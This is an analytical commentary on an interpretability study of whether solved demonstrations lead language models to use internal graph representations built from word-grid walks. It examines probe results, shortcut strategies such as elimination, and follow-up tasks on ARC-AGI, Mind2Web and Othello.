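A model might also have a usable map but fail to connect the examples to it. The prompt doesn't identify "bird" and "plane" as positions on the grid that produced the walk, so the pairs could equally well be a separate puzzle about ordinary word meanings. The closed models improved when the researchers explained what the pairs meant, which suggests that this is at least part of the problem.

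The researchers tried to rule it out for the open models by placing three solved prompts before the query. Each solved prompt contained a 500-word walk on a 5-by-5 grid and three examples of the rule. The models then received a new query word and still did poorly.

But the words were in the same places in all three walks, so this version was much like a single walk of 1,500 words with nine examples spread through it. The model never saw the same rule applied to a new arrangement, which would have indicated that the answers depend on the walk. Matsutani and colleagues add that repeating the arrangement could let a model use the answers in one solved prompt to copy or rule out answers in the next, so even a good score would have been hard to interpret. Their own tests used a new arrangement for every solved prompt, and accuracy rose.

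## Showing the model solved examples from other graphs first

Matsutani and colleagues showed models up to 32 solved problems, each with its own walk and arrangement of words, before the one to solve. All nine models they tested became more accurate. Based on the open models' activations, they argue that the solved problems lead a model to use a representation of the graph that it had already formed.

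The gain in accuracy is well supported, but it is less clear how much of it comes from using the graph, because a model can score fairly well on this task by identifying which words are left over.

### What a demonstration contains

A demonstration is a whole solved problem, with a walk of 48 to 80 words, a few pairs that show the rule, and one more pair that gives the question and its answer. The rule is always to move two steps to the right. A prompt with no demonstrations still contains rule pairs for its own grid: three for the 3-by-5 grid, ten for the 5-by-5 grid, and six for the 4-by-4 square grid, the triangular grid and the torus.

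The open models were Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-12B and Ministral-3-8B. The closed models were GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. Each accuracy figure comes from 300 test problems. Guessing at random among the words on the graph would be right about 6% of the time with 16 words and 4% with 25.

One of the published prompts uses this grid, which the model never sees:

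```
peach   citrus   apple      strawberry
lemon   lime     cherry     fig
pear    berry    cucumber   banana
prune   plum     tomato     (not visited)
```

The rule pairs are "peach" to "apple", "citrus" to "strawberry", "lemon" to "cherry", "lime" to "fig", "berry" to "banana" and "prune" to "tomato". The question is "pear", and the answer is "cucumber".

This problem is harder than it looks because the walk has only 48 words and crosses 16 of the 24 links. It steps between "berry" and "cucumber" but never between "pear" and "berry". Along the links it crosses, "cucumber" is six steps from "pear", so a model that remembered those links perfectly would not find the answer two steps away. It would have to place the words on a grid and infer the missing link.

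Such cases are probably common, because the researchers dropped any question whose answer appears exactly two places before or after the question word in the walk. They did this to stop models from copying the answer, but the filter also favours questions about the parts of the grid that the walk covered least.

### How far elimination goes

A model could answer much more easily by eliminating the words in the pairs and the question. That leaves only "cucumber", "plum" and the corner word, which the walk never reached. A model that had read only the walk wouldn't have seen the corner word, so it could ignore the grid and choose between "cucumber" and "plum".

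Matsutani and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the words of the final walk, which removes all information about which words are neighbours but keeps the list of words. The three Qwen3 models did nearly as well on shuffled walks as on real ones, so most of their improvement cannot have come from the graph.

The researchers then split accuracy into two parts for the 4-by-4 square and triangular grids. The candidate selection rate is the share of answers that are one of the three leftover words, and conditional accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Their product is the overall accuracy. A model guessing among all sixteen words would choose a leftover word 18.75% of the time and be right in a third of those cases.

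The selection rate rose with the number of demonstrations, so the models were learning to avoid words that the prompt had already used. Avoiding these words could help a lot by itself, since copying heads may otherwise pull a model towards earlier answers. Conditional accuracy also rose above one third, modestly in Llama-3.2-3B but substantially in larger models, especially the closed ones. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that elimination accounts for much, but not all, of the gain.

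That seems right, although a conditional accuracy above one third does not require a map either. If the square grid is coloured like a chessboard, two steps always lead back to the same colour. A model can read a word's colour from whether it appears at odd or even places in the walk. Of the three leftover words, one is the correct answer, and the other two are a word the rule could have started from and the word it would lead to. Those two always share a colour. If the researchers chose the pairs at random, that colour differs from the answer's in four cases out of seven, and the model can then pick the answer with certainty. Guessing in the other three cases gives an average of

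4/7 + (3/7 × 1/3) = 5/7, or about 71%.

So a model could score more than double the elimination baseline just by tracking which words alternate with which. This would not help in the "pear" problem, because all three leftover words have the same colour. The triangular grid has diagonal links that break the alternation, so results there are more informative. Even on that grid, a model might favour whichever leftover word tends to appear closest to the question word in the walk.

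On the torus, the model may have a different shortcut. Each row is four words long and joins at the ends, so two steps right and two steps left lead to the same word. If the rule wraps around, a pair that takes "pear" to "cucumber" also shows that the answer for "cucumber" is "pear".

#### Incomplete demonstrations

Matsutani and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the demonstrations. Accuracy fell substantially when the demonstrations contained pairs but no walks, further when they contained walks but had random words in place of the answers, and furthest when they contained only walks. The researchers infer that a demonstration needs both a walk and correct pairs.

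If the model is answering by elimination, we should expect much the same result. It can learn from a demonstration that the answer is a word in the walk that the pairs have not used, but only if it sees the walk, the pairs and the true answer together. Random answers would often repeat a word from an earlier pair and hide this pattern.

In another experiment, the demonstrations came from the four other kinds of graph. A question about the torus, for example, followed demonstrations on square and triangular grids. Qwen3 models still improved, so the benefit did not come only from seeing the particular shape the model would need. But words run out in the same way on any graph, so elimination could also explain this result.

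#### The closed models

With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy. All three closed models, unlike Qwen3, also did clearly better on real walks than on shuffled ones. They got a list of the allowed words, which makes elimination easier, but the list was the same in both conditions, so the gap must come from the order of the words in the walk.

This is the study's best behavioural evidence that demonstrations help a model use the graph. A gentler shuffle could strengthen it. Swapping words only between odd places, or only between even ones, would keep the alternation of colours but break most of the links. If accuracy fell as far as it did with the full shuffle, that would show that the closed models need more than the chessboard colouring.

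Researchers outside the companies can't examine these models' activations, so the measurements of internal geometry come from open models. Matsutani and colleagues ran most of those measurements on the three Qwen3 models, for which there is much weaker behavioural evidence that they use the graph.

### The graph moves to other directions

Demonstrations did not make the graph easier to read from the activations. Matsutani and colleagues compared adjacency probes trained with different numbers of demonstrations. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on the 4-by-4 grid, averaged over five random seeds. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and an overlap of 1 means identical planes.

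| Layer | AUROC, no demonstrations | AUROC, 16 demonstrations | Probe trained without, tested with 16 | Overlap of the two planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 36 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.19 |

The demonstrations did not give the model a clearer map of the graph, whatever else they changed. The probe's scores in the first two columns hardly differ and, if anything, are slightly lower with demonstrations. The normalised Dirichlet energy of the words in the walk also stayed about the same.

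The best plane for reading the graph changed, particularly in the later layers, and then stabilized. Planes fitted with 16 and with 32 demonstrations had overlaps of 0.83 to 0.97, and a probe trained on one worked on the other with no loss.

The old plane still worked after what Matsutani and colleagues describe as a relocation of the representation. When the researchers applied a probe trained without demonstrations to prompts with 16, it kept about 76% of its advantage over guessing at layer 20 and about 60% at layer 36. Two unrelated planes in Qwen3-4B's 2,560 dimensions would have an overlap of less than 0.001, so even an overlap of 0.19 indicates that the old and new planes have a good deal in common.

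There is another reason to interpret the change of plane cautiously. A new probe could still recover the graph after twenty rounds of removal, so information about the graph must be spread over many directions, and the probe finds only the best two. If many planes are almost equally good, a small change in the activations could result in quite a different one.

#### A shift at right angles

The researchers also measured the shift in the average activation of the walk's words when demonstrations come first. They call this shift the shot vector, and it was nearly perpendicular to the plane that encodes the graph. The plane itself also turned, but by a much smaller angle on average.

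One would expect a near-right angle by chance, because in 2,560 dimensions a random direction makes an angle of over 88° with any given plane. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that their interpretation also relies on the overlaps and on testing probes across conditions. They also find that the shot vector is nearly perpendicular to the task vector, but one would expect that by chance too. The task vector is the activation just before the answer, which earlier research had linked to the task a prompt demonstrates.

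Any long text before the walk would cause some shift, and sixteen demonstrations add at least 768 words in their walks alone. To test whether the shift is related to using the graph, one could put equally long but useless demonstrations first, such as ones with random answers, and compare the resulting shot vectors and planes with those from the correct demonstrations.

The distances between words changed little with the number of demonstrations. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the words were the same each time. The researchers also compared the result with prompts in which other words occupied the nodes. *Emergent Structured Representations Support* (2026) reports similar stability in a task where a model infers a concept from its description. The relations among the representations persisted across sets of demonstrations, and interventions on them affected the model's answers.

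The map that the probe finds is rough. Qwen3-4B scores 0.78, not far above the 0.73 that two clumps of words would score. The score is probably low partly because the short walks leave out many links. The map would often be too vague to identify a particular word two steps away, even if the model used it fully.

### Removing the graph in twenty rounds

Matsutani and colleagues tested whether the models used the graph directions by removing those directions with iterative nullspace projection, a method from earlier work by Shauli Ravfogel and others. They trained a probe, deleted the plane it found, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process, because a single deletion would have left too many other readable copies of the graph.

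For each word in the final walk, the deletion replaces its activation h with

h′ = h − P(h − h̄).

Here h̄ is the average over all the words in the walk, and P projects a vector onto the directions found so far. Afterwards, every word has the same position along those directions. The researchers did this at every layer and every occurrence of the word in the final walk, but did not change the demonstrations or the rule pairs.

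As a control, they changed each activation by the same amount along random directions, which is fairer than jackransome's control. They then compared the damage from the two interventions with 0 and with 16 demonstrations.

The difference between the graph intervention and the random one grew in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and in 12 of them it remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For Qwen3-4B on the 4-by-4 grid, the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Each time, with no demonstrations, the graph intervention did less damage than the random one, but with 16 demonstrations it did more. They conclude that demonstrations make the models use the graph representation more, though still only partially.

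The separate effects make this conclusion look weaker. The next table shows the typical fall in the probability of the right answer, averaged over the five graphs.

| Model | Graph removed, no demonstrations | Graph removed, 16 demonstrations | Random change, no demonstrations | Random change, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 12% | 24% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 6% | 13% | 4% |
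| Qwen3-14B | 1% | 6% | 11% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 8% | 16% | 6% |

On average, removing the graph did no more damage after 16 demonstrations than before. The comparison between removing the graph and the random intervention changed because the random intervention became much less harmful. With 16 demonstrations, removing the graph did more damage than the random intervention in only 9 of the 15 combinations.

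The researchers' reading is still defensible. If demonstrations make a model much less sensitive to disturbances in general, removing the graph should also have become less harmful. It did not, so the model may have come to depend more on those directions, offsetting its greater resilience. Qwen3-14B fits this explanation best, because on all five graphs, removing the graph did more damage after 16 demonstrations.

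The argument depends on how well the control matches the removal. In Qwen3-4B, two random directions contain on average less than 0.1% of the squared differences between the words. If the graph plane contains 5%, the control has to subtract about eight times each word's deviation from the average along the random directions to make an equally large change. This moves the words to the opposite side of their average and leaves them seven times as far apart along those directions. The control therefore creates large new differences between words, while the graph intervention erases existing ones. A model might become less sensitive to such artificial differences for reasons unrelated to the graph.

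The comparison with random directions also does little to rule out damage to other information that the task requires. A model that works by elimination has to recognise which words the walk contains and compare them with the pairs. If the graph directions also help distinguish one word from another, erasing them could damage elimination. Random directions are much less likely to carry that information.

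To check this, an experimenter could delete the same directions from shuffled prompts, whose final walk is in random order. Elimination still works on these prompts, but there is no graph to use. If the deletion hurt performance equally on shuffled and unshuffled prompts, the original result would be no evidence that the model used the graph. If it hurt performance only on the unshuffled prompts, the evidence that the model used the graph would be much stronger.

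The deletion was incomplete, so the experiment could also have underestimated how much the models rely on the graph. At layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, with 16 demonstrations, twenty rounds of deletion lowered the probe's score only from 0.76 to 0.68. Later components may also have restored some of what the researchers had deleted.

### Changes in the rule pairs and in attention

Lepori and colleagues found that the words in the rule pairs matched the graph less well than the same words in the walk. Demonstrations partly closed this gap. The normalised Dirichlet energy of the words in the pairs fell as the number of demonstrations rose, in four models and on three graphs. The graph could also be decoded more accurately from the pairs with a probe trained on the walk.

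Mixing with the preceding word cannot easily explain this, because the word before each word in the pairs is usually not its neighbour. The models must have carried some information from the walk into the pairs, but it need not have been a map position. When an induction head processes "lime" in a pair, it can retrieve the words that followed "lime" in the walk, which are its neighbours. Blending them into the activation would also lower the energy.

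Matsutani and colleagues took these measurements in the final layer, where the result can no longer affect how the model processes later words. Repeating them in the middle layers would show whether the improved geometry appears early enough to help the model answer.

The researchers also looked at attention from the last position before the answer. With 16 demonstrations, a larger share of this attention went to the final walk and a smaller share to the rule pairs, mainly in the middle and later layers of the five models they examined. The result was similar when they weighted attention by the size of the information each head passed on.

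A model must attend more to the walk to use the graph, but also to answer by elimination, because the leftover words appear only in the walk. Measuring attention to the words along the route separately from attention to the leftover words would be more informative. In the "pear" problem, a model that follows the grid should attend to "berry", which lies between the question and the answer, while a model that eliminates has no reason to, since "berry" has already appeared in a pair.

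### Are the representations still inert?

Lepori and colleagues define an inert representation for one context at a time, so their results without demonstrations still hold. Matsutani and colleagues' results agree with theirs in that setting.

The new results count against a more pessimistic reading, that the model has no component that could use the information. Demonstrations do not change the weights, so if closed models can use the order of the walk after reading a few solved problems, they already had the means to do so and did not use it with the original prompt. This is less certain for the small open models, because shuffling the walk barely affected them.

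A likely reason is that the demonstrations show how the pairs relate to the walk. After 16 solved problems with new arrangements, the model can much more easily infer that "lime" and "fig" refer to positions in the preceding sequence.

The experiment still does not show flexible use of the graph. Every demonstration applies the same rule as the final question, so a model could learn a procedure that works only for two steps in a straight line. A test of flexible use could use demonstrations of several rules, such as one step down or two steps left, followed by a question that requires a rule not among them. To keep the model from finding the answer by elimination, the pairs could use fewer words or repeat some of their answers.

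### Puzzles, websites and Othello

Matsutani and colleagues tried the same kind of prompt on three other tasks, using models from the Qwen3, Gemma-4 and Ministral-3 families. In each case, the demonstrations came from a different "world" than the question, and more demonstrations improved the score.

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which a model has to infer how one coloured grid turns into another. The researchers used 400 tasks from its first version and 120 from its second, and took the demonstrations from puzzles with other rules. These models rarely got a whole grid right, so they scored the proportion of cells that were correct, allowing two attempts. A model can raise that score without finding the rule, for example by learning to produce a grid of the right size or to leave most of the input unchanged.

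The web task used Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites. The model sees a page's code, a goal and the previous actions, and chooses the next action from a short list. The test contained 1,373 steps from 177 tasks, on websites that did not appear in the demonstrations. A step counts as a success if the model takes the correct action. Solved examples could help by clarifying the answer format or showing what sort of element people usually click.

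In each Othello problem, the model is given 8 to 52 moves written as board squares, without the name of the game, and has to give the next move. Any legal move counts as correct. Solved examples could reveal that the game is Othello or that players never use the same square twice, and either fact would help a model that keeps no accurate record of the board.

These tests show that solved examples from other settings can improve performance on tasks much more varied than the grid. However, Matsutani and colleagues probed and altered activations only in the graph task, so the gains on the other tasks are not evidence that a representation of the puzzle rule, the website or the board moved to new directions or became more useful. This would be fairly easy to test in Othello, because researchers already know how to read the board from a model's activations. They could check whether the board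 becomes easier to read after several solved games, and whether deleting its representation then makes the model choose more illegal moves.
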